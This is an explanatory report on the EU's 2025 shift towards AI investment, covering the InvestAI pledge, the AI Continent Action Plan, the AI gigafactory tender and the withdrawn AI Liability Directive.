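# The EU's 2025 turn from AI regulation to investment: InvestAI and the AI Continent Action Plan

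## The February 2025 pledge of €200 billion

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence in Europe. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings that began with a focus on AI safety. In EU budgets, "mobilising" money means bringing about investment from all sources, most of them private, rather than spending it. In April the Commission followed with a broader programme, the AI Continent Action Plan, and many commentators saw the two as a turn away from a policy that had put regulation first.

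### The rules and the new priority

The Commission is the EU's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that may propose EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, decide whether to adopt them. The EU's multiannual budget needs the unanimous agreement of the governments and the consent of Parliament, and the current one runs from 2021 to 2027. So von der Leyen could set a target in Paris and promise proposals, but she could not create new budget money or change an existing law on her own.

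The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, classifies AI by the harm it could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or policing (Annex III). Others do because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I). Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools have disclosure duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, have separate duties, with extra ones for the most capable models. The Act barely regulates most other uses of AI.

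Its original timetable had four steps, some of which later amendments moved:

| Original date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I |

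When von der Leyen spoke, then, the bans had applied for nine days and nearly everything else lay ahead.

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. Draghi argued that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China in advanced technology, that it needed roughly €750 to €800 billion of extra investment a year, and that heavy regulation held its companies back. *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study of EU funding for AI, identifies the Draghi report as the catalyst for the Commission's change of course (Warso and Keseru, 2026). Von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024 and turned Draghi's diagnosis into a strategy, the Competitiveness Compass, whose promises included cutting companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter. The Compass was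 published on 29 January 2025, thirteen days before the Paris speech (Global Trade Alert, 2025).

### Whose €200 billion

The €200 billion is the sum of two amounts von der Leyen gave in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from a private group, the European AI Champions Initiative, and announced that with InvestAI "we can top up by EUR 50 billion".

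The European Commission's same-day press release, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), gave a third figure, €20 billion, which was not in the speech and should not be added to the other two. It is the target for a new fund to finance AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training AI models. At the time, the Commission wanted four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. That was about four times as many chips as in each of the AI factories, the publicly funded supercomputing centres it was already setting up.

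The Commission's later wording makes it doubtful that the €20 billion is part of the public €50 billion. On its page about the gigafactories, the European Commission writes that the €20 billion "will be mobilised", and describes a facility that combines EU, European Investment Bank and national money to attract private investors. If some of the €20 billion is private, that part cannot belong to a public top-up, unless the €50 billion is also a target for mobilisation. The Commission did not clarify this in the speech or the press release.

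The private pledge came with more detail, though most reports of the summit left it out. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, organised the EU AI Champions Initiative and presented it the day before von der Leyen's speech. More than 60 European companies had joined, including Airbus, Siemens and the French model developer Mistral AI, and the initiative now has over 110 member organisations. According to the launch text, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, the €150 billion would come from more than 20 "international key capital allocators" rather than from these companies. The allocators included Blackstone, KKR, EQT, Warburg Pincus and General Catalyst. Von der Leyen credited "providers, investors and industry", which made the pledge sound more industrial and more European than it was.

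In that text, the investors "stand ready" to spend €150 billion over five years, from "new capital and previously raised funds", on AI companies, businesses that apply AI, and energy and data centres. The investment depends on Europe first building "a transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework" and offering projects worth investing in.

The text binds nobody, and it gives no share for any single investor and no test for deciding when Europe has succeeded. The firms would have had to invest the "previously raised funds" somewhere anyway, quite possibly in European AI. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) notes that venture funding for AI companies in Europe grew from a little over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, and asks whether the capital was coming regardless. The rise fits her suspicion that it was, but it would also fit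 the view that the pledge worked, and nobody can tell which is right without a list of deals.

The companies in the initiative also asked for what they called a "drastically simplified" regulatory framework for AI. In February, the investors themselves asked only in general terms for a friendlier framework. Warso and Keseru write that the €150 billion depended on a demand for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, which they find in the "pledge letter". But the signatories of that letter, which is on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website, welcome the AI Continent Action Plan, so they wrote it in April 2025 at the earliest. Most of them run companies or trade associations, and Blackstone, KKR and EQT are not on the list.

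### How the EU's share was to work

The Commission described the public side of the pledge as a layered fund, "with shares of different risk and return profiles", in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. In an invented example, a €100 million fund has €20 million from the EU in the bottom layer and €80 million from banks and pension funds above it. If the fund's projects lose €15 million, the bottom layer absorbs the whole loss. The banks and pension funds lose money only when losses pass €20 million. With that protection, cautious investors may fund projects they would otherwise refuse, and the EU can report that €20 million of public money mobilised €100 million. However, taxpayers lose first if the projects fail.

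An existing programme, InvestEU, applies a related principle on a large scale, using the EU budget to guarantee loans and investments by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, and by other institutions. The European Commission estimates that InvestEU had mobilised €280 billion by June 2024, of which €201 billion was private. In the same month as the Paris speech, the Commission prepared to enlarge the guarantee by €2.5 billion and expected up to €50 billion of additional investment in return, as Agence Europe's *By revising InvestEU programme, European Commission hopes to mobilise €50 billion* reported. That ratio, up to €20 of investment for each euro of guarantee, gives an idea of how little budget money a €50 billion headline can require. However, the Commission did not mention the enlargement when it launched InvestAI, and the match between the two €50 billion figures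 may be chance.

The European Commission said InvestAI's first public money would come from three existing programmes: Digital Europe, which pays for the roll-out of digital technology; Horizon Europe, the research programme; and InvestEU. Governments could add money from their cohesion envelopes, the EU funds meant to narrow the gaps between richer and poorer regions. All of this belonged to a budget that the EU had settled years earlier. According to Warso, the Commission cannot create budget money by itself, so it regroups existing funds when it comes under pressure. Regrouping does not increase the total, though Warso grants that it moves money from studying AI towards deploying it.

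### The missing account

The Commission appears never to have published a breakdown of the €50 billion. Warso thinks the figure probably included contributions from member states, and notes that neither the speech nor the press release made this clear.

The journalist Mark Halper, reporting *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* (2025) for Communications of the ACM, repeatedly asked EU officials about progress in lining up contributors, but they declined to talk. A spokeswoman for the Champions wrote back that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no details. A year later Warso and Keseru searched the EU's funding databases and commercial databases of private deals. They found no published information on how the investors would distribute the €150 billion, and reported that the €20 billion InvestAI Facility, the gigafactory fund, still lacked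 a final legal and financial structure. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a summary of their study for the digital rights network EDRi, adds that the facility had raised no private capital by that July. It also mistakenly gives the facility's size as €50 billion, where the study has €20 billion.

Some of the difficulty predates InvestAI. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, recommended that the Commission label its AI funding by consistent criteria across all programmes. The Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden, and the Council supported the refusal. The Commission would therefore have trouble calculating its share of the €200 billion even if it wanted to.

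The targets have since grown. After a summit in Dublin in November 2026, von der Leyen said the EU needed €500 billion, to come from private investment and the next long-term budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

### The size of the pledge

The €200 billion pledge matches the total of the EU's 2018 goal, which was €20 billion a year in public and private money for a decade. Warso and Keseru therefore overstate the increase when they call it tenfold. If the EU spent its part over the same five years as the investors, InvestAI would mean €40 billion a year, twice the 2018 goal. That is less than a sixth of total AI investment in the EU in 2023, which Warso puts at about €257 billion, citing an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The estimate uses a broad measure that includes research and development, and some of the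 InvestAI money may already be the kind of spending it counts.

Public support for AI companies was not new either. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024) dates from January of that year, weeks after negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act.

When von der Leyen spoke in February 2025, she was under pressure to match AI investment announcements from the United States and France. In January President Trump had announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI infrastructure in the United States. The partners planned to invest $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years, as Kroet reports in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment*. Two days before von der Leyen's speech, President Macron announced €109 billion for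 AI projects in France and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. Little of the money in either announcement was to come from the president's own government. Stargate was a private venture, and the $500 billion was an intention. The French total was mainly planned private and foreign investment, including €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates.

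InvestAI resembled both in the three quarters of its money that was private, but differed in its public funding and in who was supposed to benefit. At a meeting with European leaders the day before, von der Leyen contrasted the gigafactories with the American projects and promised that in Europe computing power "won't be a monopoly of a few" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*). Her model was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly, though she conceded that gigafactories would need the private sector "fully involved".

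In Paris, von der Leyen also mentioned an older and much smaller commitment of €10 billion for AI factories, which the EU and its member states were financing together. She said of this money, "This is not a promise", and it was firmer than any other sum she mentioned.

### What she said about the rules

US Vice President JD Vance spoke immediately before von der Leyen and warned against "excessive regulation", according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, saying that its purpose was to give 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 national ones, and that safety was in the interest of business. She also said that things had to become easier and promised to "cut red tape".

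She did not say which red tape she meant. Her defence of the Act also left her plenty of room to cut its requirements, because it rested largely on uniformity. Complying with one rulebook costs a company less than complying with 27, and that would still be true if the Act had far fewer requirements.

Warso argues that the pledge brought in little demonstrably new capital and mattered most because it let the Commission use the investors' support to strengthen the case for deregulation. She borrows the researcher Leevi Saari's phrase "inversion of conditionality" to describe financiers setting conditions for the state, when a state that hands out money would normally set them. The investors attached a condition, and the Commission welcomed the pledge without objecting to that condition. But the timing limits how much the pledge can explain. Draghi had made the case against regulatory burden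 five months earlier, and the Commission had already promised simplification in the Compass before the investors went public.

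## The AI Continent Action Plan and the gigafactory tender

On 9 April 2025, two months after the Paris speech, the Commission set out how it planned to carry out the pledge. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is a communication, a document that states the Commission's intentions but creates no legal duty. It covers five areas: computing, data, adoption, skills and easier compliance with the AI Act.

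The plan covered computing in the most detail and gave it most of the money. The Commission also promised "Data Labs" at the AI factories, where companies could find pooled and cleaned data from sectors such as health and energy. Only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024. To increase adoption, the Commission wanted an Apply AI Strategy for industry and public services, and it planned to turn its existing advice centres for small firms into "Experience Centres for AI". The skills measures ranged from basic AI literacy to attracting researchers from abroad. The compliance measures offered modest help to smaller companies and did not change the AI Act.

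Several promises came with dates:

| Promise | Date given in April 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for expressions of interest in gigafactories | 9 April 2025 | Opened that day |
| Data Union Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in November 2025 |
| Design of the InvestAI Facility, with the European Investment Bank | Second half of 2025 | No final structure by mid-2026 |
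| Official call for gigafactories | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened on 30 July 2026 |
| Proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act | By March 2026 | Not yet law |

The Commission did best on the measures that only required it to publish a document. The Apply AI Strategy appeared in October 2025, and the Data Union Strategy was only weeks late. The Cloud and AI Development Act is a bigger undertaking because Parliament and the Council have to agree to it. The Commission wants the Act to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, mainly by speeding up permits, which often take more than 48 months. The Act is also supposed to secure EU-based cloud services for the most critical uses.

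Gigafactories are a better test of the EU's turn to investment than any strategy paper, because they need land, electricity, tens of thousands of chips and companies willing to risk their own money.

### The AI factories

The smaller AI factories came first. They offer start-ups and researchers computing time, training, data and technical support. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, had selected 13 by April 2025 and later raised the number to 19. The €10 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Paris covers these sites and the EU's other supercomputers from 2021 to 2027.

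The Commission promised that all the selected factories would be "fully operational" by the end of 2025. The same plan scheduled the delivery of nine new supercomputers for 2025 and 2026, so the Commission can only have meant that the factories would be offering services by then, some of them on older machines. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. EuroHPC measures the gigafactories' computing power against the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. JUPITER has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s.

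### From four sites to seven

The Commission initially planned four gigafactories. By April 2025 it planned "up to 5", to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the July 2026 call is for up to seven. The investment target rose from €20 billion to more than €30 billion, so the budget per site stayed roughly the same, at €4 to €5 billion.

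By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes a September 2025 speech in which von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". But expressions of interest take little effort and commit nobody. These also came from those who wanted to build gigafactories with public support, so they are weak evidence of how many customers would rent the chips.

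The official call then slipped by at least seven months. One reason is that EuroHPC had no mandate to support gigafactories until the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150 on 16 January 2026, after the quarter in which the Commission had promised the call. The regulation defines a gigafactory, sets conditions for who may lead one, and limits the EU's contribution. According to Open Future, it allowed the EU and participating states to support the sites either by contributing directly or by committing to buy computing time. EuroHPC's tender uses the second option. Eighteen countries joined the purchase, as Europa Press' *Bruselas abre una convocatoria para crear siete gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported when the call opened.

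### How many chips

Reported sizes for the gigafactories differ because some figures are for the first phase of construction and others are for the finished site. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out two sizes of site, which it calls lots, and consortia build each site in two phases. The first phase must have at least 25,000 or 40,000 chips, depending on the lot, which were the figures reported in June 2026. The finished site must have at least 75,000 or 100,000, which are the figures in the final call. The figure reported in 2025 was 100,000 per site.

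| Per site | Lot 1: medium (4 sites) | Lot 2: large (3 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 (maximum, not committed) | €400 million | €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

If consortia finish all seven sites, the sites will have at least 600,000 chips in total, more than the 400,000 the Commission had in mind in February 2025. After phase 1, the minimum total is 220,000. At that stage, a medium site would be about as large as JUPITER, an existing AI factory, and even a large site would have far fewer than the 75,000 chips EuroHPC requires of a gigafactory.

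In 2025 the Commission counted "advanced AI processors" without saying which. The tender measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that does the work of four H100s counts as four, and a site full of them would reach 100,000 with 25,000 chips. EuroHPC stresses that the H100 is only a measure and that its scoring favours bidders who install the latest hardware. Still, phase 2 is unlikely to be complete before 2029, when the H100 will be about seven years old and a minimum that sounded enormous in early 2025 will be much less impressive.

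### Who pays, and when

EuroHPC will sign a contract with each winning consortium to buy computing time for public users, rather than award a construction grant. It will fix the price in advance and pay in instalments over five years. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing infrastructure, and one or more states must at least match them. The consortium covers everything else, including the building, utilities and running costs.

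Suppose a site's computing infrastructure costs €2.5 billion. The EU may pay up to 17% of that, or €425 million, and states must at least match what it pays. If the EU pays the full €425 million, public funding comes to at least €850 million. Private partners then finance at most €1.65 billion of the infrastructure, plus the costs excluded from the 17% calculation.

The private partners have to raise more than that at the start, because public payments begin only when the site is ready to operate, which may be up to 18 months after the contract. The consortium must first raise the whole €2.5 billion and then earn the €850 million back at about €170 million a year. The public contract makes it easier to borrow during construction because it provides a reliable future customer. If the site never opens, the public buyers owe the consortium nothing for computing time. This makes the arrangement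 safer for taxpayers than the layered fund the Commission described in February 2025, in which public money would absorb the first losses.

Most of the EU's share is also uncertain. Phase 1 costs the EU €1 billion, with €400 million for the four medium sites and €600 million for the three large ones. This is the only part the current multiannual budget covers. The other €4 billion belongs to phase 2. EuroHPC calls that sum indicative and says it depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. In the example, at most €100 million or €200 million of the EU's €425 million is firm, depending on the lot. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out the same gap between firm and indicative funding on the day the call opened.

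The EU may not spend the full €5 billion even if the next budget is generous. At 17% of computing infrastructure costs, its contribution would reach €5 billion only if the seven consortia spent about €29.4 billion on that infrastructure. That is nearly all of the roughly €30 billion that the Commission hopes to mobilise for the sites, including buildings. The EU will therefore pay less than its maximum unless the sites cost considerably more than €30 billion.

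### Four deadlines and no winners

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. On 30 November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press report citing unnamed sources, gave a new Lot 2 deadline of 30 December, to allow bidders more time. Both lots are therefore still open in early December 2026.

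The first extension came after EuroHPC had received no bids, according to *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), in the Spanish business outlet Economía Digital. The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, because the report appeared on 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, and companies preparing a bid worth billions have little reason to file early. The later extensions are stronger evidence of difficulty. Lot 1 was delayed because some governments had not yet found the money to match the EU's, and Lot 2 because the consortia need more time.

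Some of those consortia have been publicly identified. Spain is competing for a large site with a group that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing. Its rivals include Germany, Italy and Greece, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported in mid-November that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton would bid together. These are serious candidates, but far fewer have come forward by name than the 76 of 2025.

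The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, with construction starting that year. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 and uses its full 18 months would open its gigafactory at the end of 2028, almost four years after von der Leyen's speech. EuroHPC probably cannot postpone much further, because its €1 billion comes from a budget that ends in 2027.

### Is there enough demand?

Public buyers will pay for at most about a third of the computing infrastructure, unless member states contribute more than the EU does. Other customers have to cover the rest, along with the building, the electricity and any profit, before the chips are out of date.

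Some bidders doubt that these customers exist. The evidence is second-hand. *El tropiezo de la UE en un frente en el que quería* (2026), published by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in European failure, summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur. According to the summary, three people involved in preparing bids describe growing scepticism about the business model, and industry professionals say that very few customers want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also complain about outdated specifications and a rushed tender. RT gets at least one detail wrong, since the call was originally open for three and a half months, not two and a half. But the worry is plausible, because the Commission originally justified the gigafactories by the need to train very large models, and only a few European companies try to train one from scratch.

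The tender partly addresses this. EuroHPC now wants gigafactories to handle a model's whole life, including inference (running a finished model for its users). Far more organisations need inference than training. Of the computing time that public bodies will initially buy, half at medium sites and 40% at large ones is for ready-to-use AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and small firms. Bidders must also present a plan to widen their customer base over time.

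EuroHPC describes the public sector as an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases reduce the risk for everyone else. But it expects "exceptional volume discounts" in return, and its firm commitment to a large site, including the states' matching share, could be as little as €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. A site costs at least €4 to €5 billion, so that commitment would not be enough to save a consortium that cannot find other customers. The broader purpose makes the business case more believable, but it also moves the project further from the CERN for AI that von der Leyen described in Paris.

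### American chips and foreign clouds

Von der Leyen has presented the gigafactories as a way to make Europe more independent, and EuroHPC's rules partly serve that aim. An entity under EU control must lead each consortium. The site must be in a member state, and its own operational data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign law. Staff of the lead organisation or the site's operator must run the critical systems from inside the EU.

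The chips will still be mostly American. When the call opened, the Commission announced letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the future consortia obtain hardware, and linked them to the EU's recent trade deal with the United States. Economía Digital reported in November that stricter performance requirements were pushing bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products. EuroHPC is addressing this dependence gradually. Bidders should have European-controlled software in operation within four years of opening, but EuroHPC only encourages them to consider European chips for phase 2. DARE, its programme for developing European processors, has a budget of €240 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the infrastructure in the example above.

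Not everyone thinks this is a problem. Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle*, a commentary for the Washington-based Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that Europe should support AI computing without trying to build a "semiconductor fortress". There is a good case for this in the short run, because no European company makes a competitive substitute for Nvidia's best chips at the scale required. A strict European preference would delay the gigafactories or prevent them from being built.

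The rules for foreign cloud companies are harder to reconcile with the stated aim. Companies from outside the EU may join consortia, and Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan and India among the eligible countries. EuroHPC's stated reason is that the EU market may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs. It also allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers. Such a customer may run its part of the site independently, and the services it sells from there need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest.

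An American cloud company could thus rent a large block of chips in a publicly supported European gigafactory and resell the capacity under its own management. US law can require American providers to hand over data they store abroad, the kind of foreign access EuroHPC wants to prevent elsewhere on the site. Open Future calls the sovereignty plan a shaky bet.

EuroHPC defends the exemption by arguing that large cloud companies can make a site viable early on and European users can take up more of its capacity later. The screening of users still covers the whole site, including the capacity that anchor customers resell, and a public governance body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns. Screening can keep out an unwelcome user, but it does not change which country's law applies to the company providing the service. Under the exemption, weak demand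 also works against the sovereignty aim, because the fewer European customers a consortium finds, the more it will depend on the foreign companies that the gigafactories were supposed to make less necessary.

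## The withdrawn liability directive and the reading of a pivot

On the evening of 11 February 2025, a few hours after von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris, the Commission published its work programme for the year. An annex listed the proposals it intended to withdraw, including the AI Liability Directive, which would have made AI companies easier to sue. The Commission gave up the directive on the same day it promised money for AI companies, which helps explain why so many people saw a pivot.

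### What the directive would have changed

Someone who sues over harm from an AI system usually has to prove that another party was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is hard when the company holds all the documents and nobody can fully explain the system's output. In September 2022 the Commission proposed letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output, unless the company proved otherwise. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone analyses both measures in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

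Suppose an employer lets an AI system reject job applicants, and it rejects a qualified engineer because the provider trained it on faulty data. Under the withdrawn directive, a court could have ordered the provider to hand over its technical documentation if her claim was plausible, even before she sued. If the documents showed that the provider had skipped data checks required by the AI Act, and this was reasonably likely to have affected the system's output, the court could have presumed that it did. The European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* makes clear that she would still have had to prove that the output cost her the job.

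Her case would have been weaker if a recruiter had made the final decision with the system's advice. The proposal excluded damage "caused by a human assessment", and Frattone argues that this greatly reduced its value, because people often follow a machine's recommendation without much scrutiny. Frattone also thought that requiring claimants to show a plausible claim could overwhelm the people the proposal was supposed to help.

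Without the liability directive, victims can still use the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it now treats software as a product. It also has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, so the withdrawal matters much less to someone physically injured by a defective AI system. But it covers only personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so the engineer would get nothing for her lost salary, which is a purely financial loss. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. De Boiscuille (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, calls the result an updated version of the old regime, broader in scope but still limited in its ability to compensate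 victims.

The engineer could also complain to a regulator under the AI Act, but she would not receive the money from any fine. For compensation she would have to rely on national law, since Baker McKenzie notes that fault-based claims over AI now revert to it. National courts differ on how much a company must reveal. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret.

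### From Vance's speech to the courts

US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He criticised the EU's technology rules in particular. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

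The Commission adopted its work programme the same day and presented it to Parliament the next. It gave "No foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the directive, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The programme's annex of withdrawals also listed a long-delayed regulation on privacy in electronic communications and a proposal on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that products need to meet a technical standard.

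Parliament and the governments had six months to object. At the end of July 2025, a spokesperson said the Commission had considered their views and confirmed the withdrawal (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The formal notice followed on 6 October.

Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, had asked the Commission for its documents on the AI and patents withdrawals. He said the Commission delayed his requests, and on 22 July he announced that he would sue. The case that reached the EU's General Court on 26 September seems narrower than his announcement. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* describes it as a dispute over the patents documents only. Wölken argues that the Commission justified secrecy by citing an ongoing decision-making process when it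 had already made the decision, and that it failed to identify and keep all the relevant records. The case was pending in late 2025, and no ruling has been reported since.

Parliament went to court over the withdrawal of the patents proposal but not over that of the liability directive. According to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026), Parliament voted 334 to 294 in November 2025 to sue the Commission over the patents withdrawal, and no judgment is expected before 2027. Eight days after the vote, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a similar lawsuit over AI liability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

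### Did American pressure cause the withdrawal?

Wölken has pointed out that the withdrawal came after von der Leyen and Vance met in Paris. In October 2026 the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak went further and told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The speech itself is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal. The Commission plans a work programme well in advance, and to respond to the speech it would have had to add the directive to the annex within hours. It had also promised simplification in the Competitiveness Compass two weeks earlier.

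Several of the governments that had to approve the directive, led by France, were already questioning whether it was needed at all, Bertuzzi reported in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (2024). They objected that it conflicted with national rules and overlapped with the Product Liability Directive, and that no court cases showed a need for it. Even governments that liked its aims found it too complex. The article appeared on 24 October 2024, twelve days before Trump won the US election. In *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (2024), Bertuzzi reported that France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to kill the proposal at a meeting on 11 November.

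The directive also had opponents in Parliament. Two weeks before the summit, Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting one committee's opinion, called for its rejection, and the German liberal Svenja Hahn said existing law covered every known case (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

However, Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had said that it wanted to continue work on the directive. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the proposal in Parliament, planned to publish a draft report in June and hold the final votes in early 2026. The Commission had updated the text in July 2024 to match the AI Act. LexisNexis reported that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended the withdrawals by saying that some proposals had been "stuck, at times for many years". That makes the delay sound worse than it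 was, because lawmakers had deliberately suspended work on the directive until they finished the AI Act, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains. The Commission's "no foreseeable agreement" was therefore a prediction, made before Parliament had produced a draft report.

It was probably correct. Despite its earlier interest, Poland joined France in backing the withdrawal, according to ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive*. The governments' resistance is enough to explain why the directive failed, but not why the Commission gave up when it did. Fear of American retaliation may have contributed, as may the Commission's wish to show that it was cutting red tape. The Commission's internal drafts could help settle the matter, because if the directive was already on the withdrawal list in January, the meeting with Vance cannot have put it there. Wölken's lawsuit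 may not produce those drafts even if he wins, since it seems to concern only the patents proposal.

### Deregulation, a change of emphasis or mostly talk

Many lawyers and politicians took the withdrawal as a sign of real deregulation. The law firm WH Partners, in Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive*, linked it to a wider shift towards deregulation and to von der Leyen's promise in Paris to cut red tape. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* welcomed it as relief at a time when digital laws were "growing like mushrooms".

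Voss, who belongs to the same political family as von der Leyen, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would lead to a "Wild West" benefiting only big technology companies. He also argued that it would hurt European business, because start-ups would face 27 national liability systems. This argument is awkward for von der Leyen, who had defended the AI Act that same day by arguing that one set of rules is better than 27. But the directive would have done little to solve this problem. Frattone points out that it left the definition of fault to national law, so companies would have needed local lawyers anyway. She concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

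Warso makes a related criticism, arguing that the €200 billion pledge mainly served to justify looser rules. The directive's withdrawal is weak evidence for this, because governments were trying to stop the directive months before any investor made a public pledge.

Other commentators saw a change of emphasis. Ross Kelly, in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, saw both InvestAI and the withdrawal as pragmatic. In his view, the EU needs AI developers of its own and American investment, or it could lose its influence over AI safety. Kelly probably exaggerates that danger. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, so the EU's influence comes largely from the size of its market. The article also quotes Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and called the withdrawal a sensible way to "clean up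 the patchwork" of AI rules. He argued that existing law could resolve many of the disputes and that other claims would have failed anyway. That may be true of physical injuries, but the Product Liability Directive does not cover losses like the engineer's.

Open Future, a European think tank that tracks the AI Continent Action Plan, describes the plan as a strategic shift that put industrial competitiveness "alongside regulation". That fits the plan itself, which left the AI Act unchanged. Whether it also fits the withdrawal of the liability directive depends on what the withdrawal is compared with. Nobody lost an existing right, because the directive was never in force, but the EU gave up a good deal of its earlier approach. The Commission had presented liability as the counterpart of the AI Act, with one law to prevent harm and the other to help people obtain compensation. Kai Zenner,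 who works for Voss, recalls in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that Europe had hoped to compete through trust, even if its AI was slower than its rivals', and that a clear route to redress was part of the idea.

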